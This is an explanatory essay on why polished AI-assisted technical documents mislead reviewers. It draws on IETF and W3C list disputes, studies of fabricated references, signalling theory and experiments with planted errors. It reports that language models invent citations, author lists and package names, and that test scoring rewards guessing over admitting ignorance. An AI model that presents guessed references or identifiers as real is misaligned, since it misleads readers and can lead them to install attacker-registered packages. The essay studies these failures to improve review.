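# Reviewing long AI-assisted documents: why polished writing misleads reviewers, and what it costs to check references, names and claims

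## What reviewers of technical documents have to check

Protocol specifications, scientific papers, legal filings and official reports usually go through review before other people rely on them. A reviewer reads the document, tests some of its contents, and tells an editor, a committee or the authors whether it is sound. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have changed how authors work far more than how reviewers do. An author can now generate a long, well-written technical document in minutes, but a reviewer may need days to find out whether its references exist, its identifiers are real, its examples run and its claims are true.

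In 2026 participants at two standards bodies complained about this at length. One was the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that the internet runs on. Much of its work happens on open mailing lists, where anyone can post a proposal (an Internet-Draft) or comment on someone else's. On 7 February Nick Hilliard started a thread there titled *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*. In the opening message, quoted in full by Moriarty (2026), Hilliard wrote that a person has to think before answering an email, while a model's answer goes out in seconds whether it is useful or garbage. Hilliard feared that people would eventually burn out. Hilliard (2026) later wrote that people give a model the address of a draft, ask it for three substantial problems in a form that suits an IETF list, and paste the output into an email. Snijders (2026) had seen AI-written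 drafts followed by AI-written reviews of them from other senders. Snijders objected to the imbalance between the sender's effort and the receiver's burden, and compared the effect to a volumetric attack, which overwhelms a server with traffic. By August Farrell and Feng (2026) had posted a draft urging the IETF to develop guidelines.

Not everyone in the thread agreed. Wilton (2026) had recently submitted a draft written mostly by a model, and thought the model had done a pretty good job, probably better than Wilton's own first attempt would have been. Wilton had reviewed and improved the text, and had told the people asked to comment on it how it was written. But Wilton was judging their own draft, and it offered guidelines, not a protocol. Openly labelled drafts are also probably better than AI-written drafts in general. John Levine (2026) expected the people whose drafts suffer most from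 AI writing to lie about using it, so the label would appear mainly on drafts by authors who took care.

The other dispute broke out in April in the Credentials Community Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which discusses digital credentials and identifiers. Engvall (2026), until then a passive observer, wrote that discussions had become hard to follow because they kept ending in chatbots arguing with each other. The next day Dorn (2026) posted a long AI-written essay on the division of labour between people and models, with the prompt at the top. The prompt was for an "extensive dissertation", and Sporny (2026) stopped reading at those two words. Dorn had sent more than 580 people a text that would take hours to read and analyse but had taken a fraction of that time to generate. Sporny called this an "asymmetric information overloading attack". Another member had announced 15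 IETF draft specifications, among much else, produced in under two weeks, and Sporny had no hope of reviewing most of it. Sporny liked one contributor's revised dashboard, but the same contributor had sent so many other generated projects that Sporny lost the will to comment on it. Capell (2026) did not want a ban, but complained that such text, though it may contain useful insights, takes longer to read than to generate.

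These complaints are not measurements, and careful AI-assisted posts may have gone unremarked. But the difficulty they describe is real, and one sentence in Dorn's essay shows that it involves more than reading time. According to that sentence, 5.2% of the software packages that commercial models recommend to programmers do not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-weight models (which anyone can download). The source list credits "Vu et al. (2024)". A reviewer who wanted to rely on the figures would have to find that paper and then find the figures in it. Both percentages appear to come from a real 2024 study by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, which has a different title. So the numbers may well be right and the reference wrong, which a reviewer could not tell from the sentence alone.

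### How a model comes to write a false reference

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces hallucinations to this training, because the text has no labels for true and false, only examples of fluent language. Models learn regular patterns almost perfectly, which is why large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. An arbitrary fact that appears only once or twice, such as somebody's birthday, follows no pattern, so the model may give a plausible guess instead. The research paper of the same name reports that three chatbots, asked for the title of a dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, gave three different titles and years, all plausible but wrong.

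Most of a reference follows a predictable pattern. It has surnames and initials, a year, a title made of the field's usual words, a journal that publishes on the subject, a volume and a page range. A language model writes each part as a likely continuation of the text so far, and without a search tool it can't look the work up. If a real reference appears often enough in the training text, the most likely continuation is that reference. Otherwise, the model may combine details from several works.

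Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined one such reference. Asked for recent papers on a method of customer analysis, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers. Niimi traced some of the authors' names, the opening of the title and the journal to different genuine publications, and judged the remaining details fictitious. Niimi then had the model generate 100 references in computer science and checked them by hand. Among references to works that did exist, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the work's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75. Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced entries almost word for word. A model therefore tends to be right about the famous papers a reviewer would recognise, and makes more errors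 in references to works that few people know.

One part of a reference can also be wrong while the others are right. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine models write references from memory and found that author names were wrong far more often than other fields. They also trained simple classifiers to detect errors from one model's internal activity. A classifier that worked on one field did little better than chance on the others, which suggests that no single internal signal marks a bad reference. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models without web search and found that those released in 2026 still invented about a third of their references. Even when the paper was real, the author list was wrong about half the time, usually because the model kept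 the first author and made up the rest. One model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics.

Models often guess instead of leaving the gap empty, partly because of how developers score them. On a test that counts only right answers, a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. OpenAI published results for two of its models on a set of factual questions. One of them, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and only 26% wrong, but it would rank lower on a table of accuracy. Models still differ in how often they decline. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the requests, while 24 of the 26 models declined fewer than 3%.

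Search tools help because they let a model copy a record instead of composing one. But *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may still corrupt the record while processing the search results.

Identifiers go wrong in the same way. Programs in the language Go often fetch packages from the code-hosting site GitHub. The code-writing models in *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) followed this convention, but more than half of the GitHub addresses they wrote were false, typically the real site followed by the name of a repository that nobody had created.

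### Four kinds of item

A reviewer can check a technical document item by item. Its references, names, examples and claims make up most of what readers take on trust.

A reviewer can do an existence check on a reference to find out whether the cited work exists. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to works that nobody wrote from references to real works with corrupted details. A patient reader may still find the right paper if the year or co-authors are wrong, but not if the reference is non-existent (many writers say "hallucinated citation"). According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), non-existent references have the correct format, suit their context, and are nearly indistinguishable from genuine ones until somebody looks them up.

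Technical documents also contain many names that work only if some authority recognises them. A namespace is a set of names under one authority, such as the packages in a software repository or the terms of a published vocabulary. A registry is the authoritative list of those names, so a reviewer can check whether a name exists and get a yes-or-no answer. This check can matter more than checking a reference, because a false package name in code is "an installation request rather than a textual claim" (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how, if an attacker has registered the invented name, a reader or coding agent that follows the instruction may install the attacker's program.

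Examples are the code, sample messages and sample data files that readers will copy. The reviewer runs each one, or feeds it to the software that should accept it, and any that fails is faulty. The reviewer also has to read the examples, because one that runs may still illustrate the wrong thing.

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own, such as "the new format makes messages 30% smaller". If the claim cites a source, the reviewer can do a support check, which means opening the cited work and seeing whether it supports the claim. If it cites nothing, the reviewer has to rely on personal knowledge, a literature search or an experiment. Claims are the most laborious of the four to check because there is no registry of true statements.

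### The sample document

The calculations of the cost of review use an invented 40-page proposal for a technical standard, with invented faults. Real documents can have similar faults. The Next Web reported that a draft AI policy from South Africa contained non-existent references. The sample document contains the following.

| Kind of item | Number | What is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|
| References | 60 | 3 are non-existent |
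| Registry names | 30 | 2 are invented |
| Examples | 10 | 1 does not run |
| Claims | 120 | 60 rest on one reference each; 60 have no source |

That makes 220 items, an average of 5.5 per page. Six of the first 100 are faulty. The number of false claims among the other 120 is left open, since no reviewer would know it at the start. The reviewer also doesn't have the right-hand column, and sees only 40 pages of clear prose with a full reference list.

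### The asymmetry as a claim to test

The complaints on both mailing lists come down to one proposition: an AI-assisted document costs its readers much more to check than it cost its author to produce. For the sample document, the readers' cost is

*R* = *n* × (60*a* + 30*b* + 10*c* + 60*d* + 60*e*)

where *n* is the number of readers who each check everything, *a*, *b* and *c* are the times it takes to check one reference, one name and one example, *d* is the time for a claim with a source and *e* the time for a claim without one. The author's writing time appears nowhere in the formula. A model that writes twice as fast leaves *R* where it was. In that sense the models have not made any single check slower; they have removed most of the hours that an author used to spend on the other side of the comparison. The multiplier *n* explains much of the anger on the lists. If only six of 580 subscribers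 give a text two hours each, the group has spent twelve hours on it.

Monperrus argues that machines must check machine-written work as well as produce it. A careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate one research paper, and a model can draft fifty in that time, so reviewers who try to keep up will end up rubber-stamping. The IETF thread gives some reason for doubt, because machines were already writing reviews there and Snijders found that these lacked substance too. A member of the W3C group made a milder suggestion, that readers paste long posts into a model themselves. Engvall (2026), in *Re: The Slopification of the CCG*, replied that meaning can then get lost twice, once when a model approximates what the author intended and again when another model summarises the result.

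The proposition should fail under two conditions. The first is that the author is careful. An author who has opened every source and run every example has spent the time that AI saved in drafting, and will have removed most of the faults before anyone else sees the text. Wilton regarded this checking as part of what a name on a draft already means, that the author is willing to stand by its content. Moriarty asks the same of students, who must read an assignment themselves before their teacher does. But a reader cannot see this care. Forty checked pages may look the same as forty unchecked ones, and a reader with no other information faces the same *R* for both.

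The other condition is a format that a program can check with almost no effort. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a design in which the model writes only a short code for each source. Ordinary software then confirms that the code belongs to a document in the database and inserts the full reference. For package names, *PackMonitor* proposes monitoring the model's output during generation to block every name that doesn't exist. Dorn's essay argues for the same principle in standards work, where each contribution would come with an example and a test that software can validate. Whether the output is software that can be run also explains part of the disagreement about how useful the models are. Carvalho (2026), who thinks they can speed up standards work a hundredfold in the right hands, offered a working server built in a few months as evidence, and many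 of a server's faults show up when it runs. Hilliard contrasted protocol specifications with penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a system. The tester needs only one success, and ten failed attempts do little harm, but in a specification a hit rate of 10% "matters a lot".

Formats of this kind could cover at most the references, names and examples in the sample document, which make up 100 of its 220 items. Reviewers would still have to check the 120 claims. Software can confirm that a cited paper exists, but this does not show that the paper supports the sentence that cites it.

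## Why good writing used to indicate careful work

Few reviewers would check all 60 references in the sample document, let alone all 120 claims. They read the text, look up whatever seems doubtful, and judge the rest partly by how well the author writes. This reviewer heuristic misleads people now, but it used to be reasonable.

Reviewers don't have time to check everything in a long document, so they have to take part of it on trust. Polished writing used to take effort, and in a technical subject it also took knowledge, because it is hard to write forty orderly pages about a protocol you don't understand. Authors who had done the work properly already knew the definitions, exceptions and numbers, so they could write them up more easily than authors who had not. Careful authors therefore produced polished writing more often than careless ones, and polish gave reviewers some evidence about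 the parts nobody had checked. Fahn and Li, writing about office work, describe length, polish and coherence as "imperfect but informative signals of effort".

Checking also seemed quick when writing took a long time, a point from *Cheaper Production Makes Verification Expensive*, a column in the newsletter Capital Gains. An author who had spent 100 hours on a proposal could open every reference in another five, adding 5% to the job. If a model writes the proposal in ten minutes, the same five hours of checking make the job 31 times as long.

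### Spence's model

Most of the argument depends on the premise that careful authors could write well with less effort than careless ones. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains why such a difference matters so much. In its example, an employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can see the applicant's education. A signal, in this sense, is a visible feature that people can acquire by spending money, time or effort, and that carries information about a hidden one.

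Suppose that one group of applicants is worth 1 to an employer and another group is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studies enough to earn 2 is left with 2 − *y*\*, which is less than 1 if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive applicant who does the same is left with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. So at any threshold between 1 and 2, only the more productive group studies. The employer's belief that education indicates productivity is then correct, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive.

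In documents, polish corresponds to education, soundness to productivity, and the reader's trust to the wage. The match is not exact, since writing something out clearly often does improve it. But the same condition applies. Polish separates careful authors from careless ones only if it is so much harder for the careless ones that they don't bother.

If a writing tool cuts both groups' costs to a tenth, a threshold of 1.5 no longer separates them. The less productive group used to stay out because reaching the threshold cost 1.5 for a gain of 1, but its cost is now 0.15, so it joins in. In theory, a new threshold anywhere between 10 and 20 would separate the groups again. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, reaches a similar result in a fuller model, where easier imitation can leave the signal working but force able people to produce much more to stand out. But nobody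 can make a definition ten times clearer, so the obvious way to keep signalling is to write more pages, which makes the reviewer's job harder. If the tool makes the two groups' costs equal, no threshold can separate them.

Spence also showed that a requirement can persist after it stops being useful. If readers distrust anything unpolished, every author will polish, because being distrusted is worse than the effort of polishing, and the polish will tell readers nothing. Vaccari's able senders can instead offer evidence that AI cannot easily supply for them, such as a supervised work trial. The closest equivalent in a technical proposal is probably a working implementation. AI has made those easier to produce too, but a reviewer can test one by running it.

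### The likelihood ratio

How much a reader should learn from polish depends on one fraction, the likelihood ratio:

*P*(polished | sound) / *P*(polished | unsound)

The top of the ratio is the share of sound documents that are polished, and the bottom is the share of unsound documents that are polished. A reader multiplies their initial odds that a document is sound by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The percentages below are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

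| Situation | Sound documents with polish | Unsound documents with polish | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a polished document is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish is costly | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Polish is nearly free | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Polish is nearly free, but some careful authors avoid AI | 85% | 90% | 0.94 | 49% |

Nearly all of the fall in the ratio comes from the unsound documents. Most careful authors already wrote well and had little room to improve, while careless authors had a lot. The last row shows that the ratio can drop below 1 if careful authors are somewhat more likely to do their own writing and leave a few flaws in the prose. Polish is then weak evidence that a document is unsound.

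The proportion of sound documents that reviewers receive may also change. If easier writing leads to three unsound documents for every sound one, a polished document in the second row has a 26% chance of being sound.

The closest measurement of such a fall comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where applicants send a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before language models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Better-fitting proposals had taken more effort, and effort predicted finished work, so employers had good reason to prefer them. After language models came into wide use, the fit of a hired applicant's proposal no longer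 predicted whether they would complete the job. In proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, a better fit went with less effort.

### Two million preprints

For scientific papers, the largest study is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It uses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which covers mostly physics, mathematics and computing, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv, and 676,000 from the Social Science Research Network (SSRN).

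The researchers inferred language model use from vocabulary because the preprints do not record it. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and counted how often each word occurred in the two versions. They used those counts to estimate the share of sentences in each later abstract that a model had probably altered. They classified an abstract as LLM-assisted if that share was above 10%.

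They then compared each author's monthly output before and after the first such abstract with the output of authors who never had one. Relative to these non-users, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The rise ranged from 23.7% to 89.3% across servers and groups of authors. In a simpler estimate, arXiv authors, who had averaged 2.38 papers in 2022, posted 0.83 more a year. The rises shrank to 20.1%, 15.8% and 42.5% when the researchers counted only abstracts with an estimated share above 50%, perhaps because many real users then fell into the comparison group. Authors who were about to become more productive may also have been the ones who took up the tools, and Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish cause and effect from the data. Even the lowest figures would mean a good deal more reading for the same pool of reviewers.

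More complex abstracts went with a higher chance of publication among preprints with no sign of LLM use, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted ones. The researchers measured complexity with the Flesch reading-ease score, reversed so that longer sentences and longer words score higher. Their measure of quality was whether a journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. They found the same reversal in 28,000 review reports on 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. It also appeared when they counted syllables per word or promotional words, but was much weaker for sentence length.

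The reversal is small, because complexity is only weakly related to publication in both unassisted and assisted papers. Based on the coefficients in the supplement, a ten-point rise in complexity, roughly one more syllable in every eight or nine words, goes with about 4% higher odds of publication for an unassisted arXiv paper and about 9% lower odds for an assisted one. After adjusting for the paper's field and month, the difference is about 2% in either direction. So readers could learn little from complexity even in papers that people wrote themselves.

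Complexity also differs from polish. A good editor often shortens words and sentences, which lowers the complexity score. Publication reflects reviewers' judgment, so it doesn't establish that a paper was right. If reviewers favored learned prose, complex papers would be published more often even if they were no better. Complex LLM-assisted papers may have done worse because reviewers recognized weak work despite the prose, as Kusumegi and colleagues believe, or because reviewers disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot. Nobody in the study checked a reference or reran an analysis, and finding out what readers miss would take experiments with known errors.

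Detecting LLM use from vocabulary also introduces a bias. Authors who heavily rework a model's text tend to escape detection, so the LLM-assisted group probably overrepresents those who pasted the output with little revision. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analyzes 69,209 health informatics articles and suggests that assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship. It also points out that editors, translators and mentors have always helped with scientific prose. This is broadly consistent with the likelihood ratio, since polish can stop being evidence of care without becoming evidence of carelessness.

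### What polishing removes

A reviewer might hope that polished text still contains the old information, and that they can learn to recover it with practice. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested a version of this idea on everyday messages. They gathered 33,841 short texts, such as tweets, online comments and requests, that human annotators had already rated for one or more of six social signals: emotional intensity, politeness, toxicity, irony, empathy and distress. Sentiment and topic served as controls, since polishing should not change them.

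Four open-weight models were told to rewrite the messages, for example by polishing the text while keeping its meaning. Another model, trained on the original messages to predict the human ratings, then predicted ratings from both versions. The loss was measured by how much less closely its predictions matched the human ratings after polishing.

The losses were large but selective. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the text, and the correlation between predicted and actual toxicity fell from 0.83 to 0.35, which is 42% of its former value. The politeness signal kept 67% of its strength, while irony and topic kept nearly all of theirs. Across all the polishing conditions, each 10% of text changed reduced the toxicity signal by 9.7 percentage points and the politeness signal by 7.8, but reduced irony, empathy, sentiment and topic by less than one point each. Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the text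 and lost little. Translating messages into German and back changed 21% of the text and kept at least 89% of every signal, so rewording alone does not explain the losses. The polishers removed what style guides tell writers to remove. For example, Llama deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that had any.

Chen and Chen then retrained the reader on polished messages, which recovered 39% of the loss for toxicity and 54% for politeness. Retraining would have recovered the whole loss if polishing had moved every message along the scale by the same amount. The rest was lost because polishing had turned mild and hostile messages into nearly the same text. A general language model, told that the messages had been polished and asked to judge the original writer, recovered only 6% of the toxicity loss.

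This evidence comes from short messages read by models, and it concerns hostility rather than carelessness, but the mechanism probably carries over in part. A misused term or a confused sentence can alert a technical reader to carelessness, as swearing alerts a moderator to hostility. Polishing removes both kinds of clue, so even an experienced reviewer can't see them. But it doesn't repair a non-existent reference or make two inconsistent numbers agree. Reviewers find those faults by checking the references and numbers, not by judging the prose.

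### Writers in a second language

Judging care by polish was unfair, which is the strongest reason not to regret losing the heuristic. Under Spence's condition, polish must be harder for careless authors to produce than for careful ones, but it is also harder for people writing in a second language, however careful they are. Spence mentions in a footnote that signalling costs may differ between groups.

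The 80% and 20% in the first row of the table could hide a large difference of this kind. Suppose half of all authors write in a second language, and care is equally common in both halves. First-language authors polish 95% of their sound documents and 35% of their unsound ones. For second-language authors, the figures are 65% and 5%. The averages are still 80% and 20%, but a reviewer who rejects every unpolished document will reject 5% of the sound documents by first-language authors and 35% of those by second-language authors.

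The evidence from preprints is consistent with this. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% among LLM users with Asian names at Asian institutions, against 40.0% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the larger gains to the greater effort of writing in a second language. Names and workplaces only roughly indicate a person's first language, and the figures measure how much these authors wrote, not whether reviewers had undervalued their work. Still, a difficulty that large probably kept some good work from being read.

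So the signal reviewers have lost was partly a prejudice against unpolished writing. Losing it helps the authors it held back, but does not help a reviewer decide which of 120 claims to trust.

### Whether reviewers adapt

Readers notice when a cue stops working, at least in markets. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than five million applications on Freelancer.com around April 2023, when the site gave some members a tool that wrote tailored cover letters. Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and the weakest writers gained most. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. The drop came within a month and was larger among employers with recent hiring experience. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so applicants who tailored their own letters lost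 the credit for it.

Reviewers may learn more slowly than employers, because a reviewer who approves a paper with three non-existent references may never hear about them. An employer finds out within weeks whether the freelancer finished the job, and in Spence's model this feedback corrects the employer's beliefs.

The content of reviews may be changing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and LLM-written reviews for ICLR 2026 and finds that the LLM-written ones focus less on clarity and more on reproducibility. But an LLM can generate requests for reproducibility without having tried to reproduce anything.

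Readers who stop trusting prose may rely on the author's reputation instead. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on an author's pedigree and institution, which would undo much of what newcomers and second-language writers have gained. Their data do not test this, but the employers on Freelancer.com did something similar. As tailored letters lost their value, the correlation between replies and applicants' reputation scores rose by 22%.

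Referees respond to status when they can see it. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees reviewed the same paper under different author names. When the paper carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejection. The figure was 48% with no name and 65% with only the junior co-author's name. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether AI has made this bias worse.

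Kuhle contributes a model of why it might get worse. An author's reputation, *ρ*, is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader gains *V* from using a correct result, loses *D* from using a wrong one, and incurs a cost *c* to check. Checking is worthwhile only if *ρ* lies between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. Below that range readers ignore the paper, and above it they believe it unchecked. With *V* = 1, *D* = 2 and a checking cost of 0.2, readers check authors with reputations from 0.2 to 0.9. As papers become easier to write, more of them compete for the same attention, and the effective cost of checking each one rises. At a cost of 0.5 the range shrinks to 0.5 to 0.75, and at two-thirds it vanishes. Readers then choose what to use by reputation alone. The process reverses if AI cuts checking time proportionally faster than it cuts the cost of writing.

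Reputation would be a poor replacement even if it were fair. Galdin and Silbert estimated that what employers could observe about freelancers, including their ratings on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. Academic reputations may well be more informative, but an author's reputation doesn't show which items in a document are faulty. A reviewer who relies on it for the sample document accepts the 3 non-existent references along with the 57 real ones.

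## What readers miss when a document is polished

Long before language models could polish writing, researchers at two medical journals planted errors in papers and sent the papers to the journals' own reviewers, who missed most of the errors.

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote up an invented trial of a migraine drug for *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998) and put ten major and thirteen minor errors in the manuscript. They sent it to the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 replied. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who recommended revision found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

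Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a copy of a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish and added eight errors. They wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they can't see the authors' names, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither changed how many errors they found. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none.

The largest of these experiments also used *BMJ* reviewers. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper.

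| Experiment | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3.4 |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 (not graded) | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 |

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such trials, reports that reviewers in the last experiment spent an average of nearly two hours on each paper, so they were not rushing. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may improve reviewers' ability to detect errors, but only slightly.

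A reviewer who has found two fatal errors may see no point in listing the other seven, so these averages could understate what reviewers noticed. That explanation doesn't apply to reviewers who thought the paper publishable, and they found fewer errors than the others. Even if three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding a given error, 36% of the errors would get past all three, or more than three of the nine. The real figure is probably higher, because reviewers tend to find the same errors. In all three papers that Schroter and colleagues used, reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments.

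These rates do not apply to the three non-existent references in the sample document. A reviewer who knew enough about clinical trials could have found the planted errors by reading carefully, but careful reading cannot show that a cited paper does not exist. No one compared the test papers with rougher versions, so the experiments show how much expert reviewers miss in ordinary professional prose, but not whether polish makes them miss more.

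### Three possible effects

Polish could mislead readers in three ways, which people who complain about AI writing often treat as one. Readers may find a statement more believable because it is easy to read. They may think better of work that seems to have taken effort. Or they may stop looking for faults because nothing in the text makes them pause. It matters which of these is happening because, for example, telling readers that a draft took ten minutes to generate should correct a mistaken impression of effort but won't make the sentences any harder to read.

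In a classic study, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones about as often as chance. The effect of repetition is better documented. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled the studies and found that people are moderately more inclined to believe a statement they have met before. *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) compared repetition with visual clarity and found that repetition had more influence on judgments of truth, while clarity had more influence on judgments of beauty.

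A language model that polishes a proposal does neither of these things, since the reviewer is usually reading its claims for the first time, in ordinary black type. Studies of prose style are more relevant, but their findings conflict. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, gave 32 academics easier and harder versions of passages from management journals. The content was the same, but the academics rated the research in the harder versions as more competent.

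The best-known study on effort is *The Effort Heuristic* by Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004). They told some participants that a poet had spent 4 hours on a poem and others that it had taken 18, and the second group rated the poem higher. An experiment with paintings gave a similar result, even among people who called themselves art experts. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *The Effort Heuristic Revisited* and got mixed results. Unlike the participants, a reviewer has to infer the effort from the text. Under the signalling model, that inference used to be sound, so some of what looks like a bias may be a good habit that no longer works.

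The idea that hard-to-read text keeps readers alert has held up worst. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, gave 40 students three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Of the students who read the puzzles in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small, faint font. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people down a little but had no effect on their answers.

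So making a proposal harder to read probably won't improve reviews of it. But a confusing passage, such as a garbled definition, might still help by showing a reviewer where to look, whether or not it makes them think harder in general. The font experiments couldn't test this because a hard-to-read font affects every line equally.

### The Atlassian experiment

The most direct test of AI polish comes from Atlassian, which sells collaboration software. Its research group recruited 950 office workers and analysed the answers of 903, after discarding suspicious responses. Each worker evaluated a draft proposal to reduce IT help desk requests by creating a self-help site. The researchers deliberately included two flaws. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it would measure success by visits to the site instead of by the fall in requests.

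One group read an unpolished version. A second group read a version that AI had polished, which Atlassian defines as fixing the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third group read the polished version with an "Early Draft" label and an explicit request for feedback.

Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the unpolished one to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. They were 1.7 times as likely to agree that the author had put in a lot of effort, and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalized.

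With the label, the share of people who thought the draft was highly finalized fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the unpolished version. Atlassian concludes that the label "almost entirely" removes the effect of polish. But the published figures on the label cover only how finished the draft seemed, how much effort people saw in it and how willing they were to criticise it, not how many people in the labelled group found the flaws. The label also came with a request for feedback, so it is impossible to tell whether the label or the request made people more forthcoming.

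How finished the draft seemed may best explain why readers flagged fewer flaws in the polished version. They read it 31% more slowly than the rough draft and spent 62% more time reviewing it, so by this measure it was harder to read, and ease of reading can't explain the result. Perceived effort doesn't explain it well either. With the label, 69% of readers saw a lot of effort in the draft, up from 64% without it, yet they were willing to criticise again. Some readers may have noticed a flaw in the polished version and kept quiet because it seemed too late to mention it. If so, the effect should be weaker in formal review, where finding faults is the reviewer's job.

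Atlassian ran this study itself, using a single document, and a language model coded the written answers. The company reports only relative drops. A 22% drop could mean a fall from 80% to 62%, which would matter a great deal, or from 10% to 8%, which could easily be chance with about 300 people in each group.

### Citations and length

A long reference list also makes a document look finished. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations raise trust by themselves. Each of 303 participants typed in ten questions, which ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The researchers found the cited pages by searching the web for the answer after ChatGPT had written it, so the citations could not have made it more accurate. Some participants instead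 got random citations taken from other people's questions.

People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, yet people checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. On a scale of 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random citations people had checked, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People also gave lower ratings to answers they had checked, although they may have checked them because they were already suspicious.

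The same pattern appears when people choose between two answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public who had put their own questions to pairs of anonymous chatbots with web search. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The number of irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly (coefficient 0.273) as the number of supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

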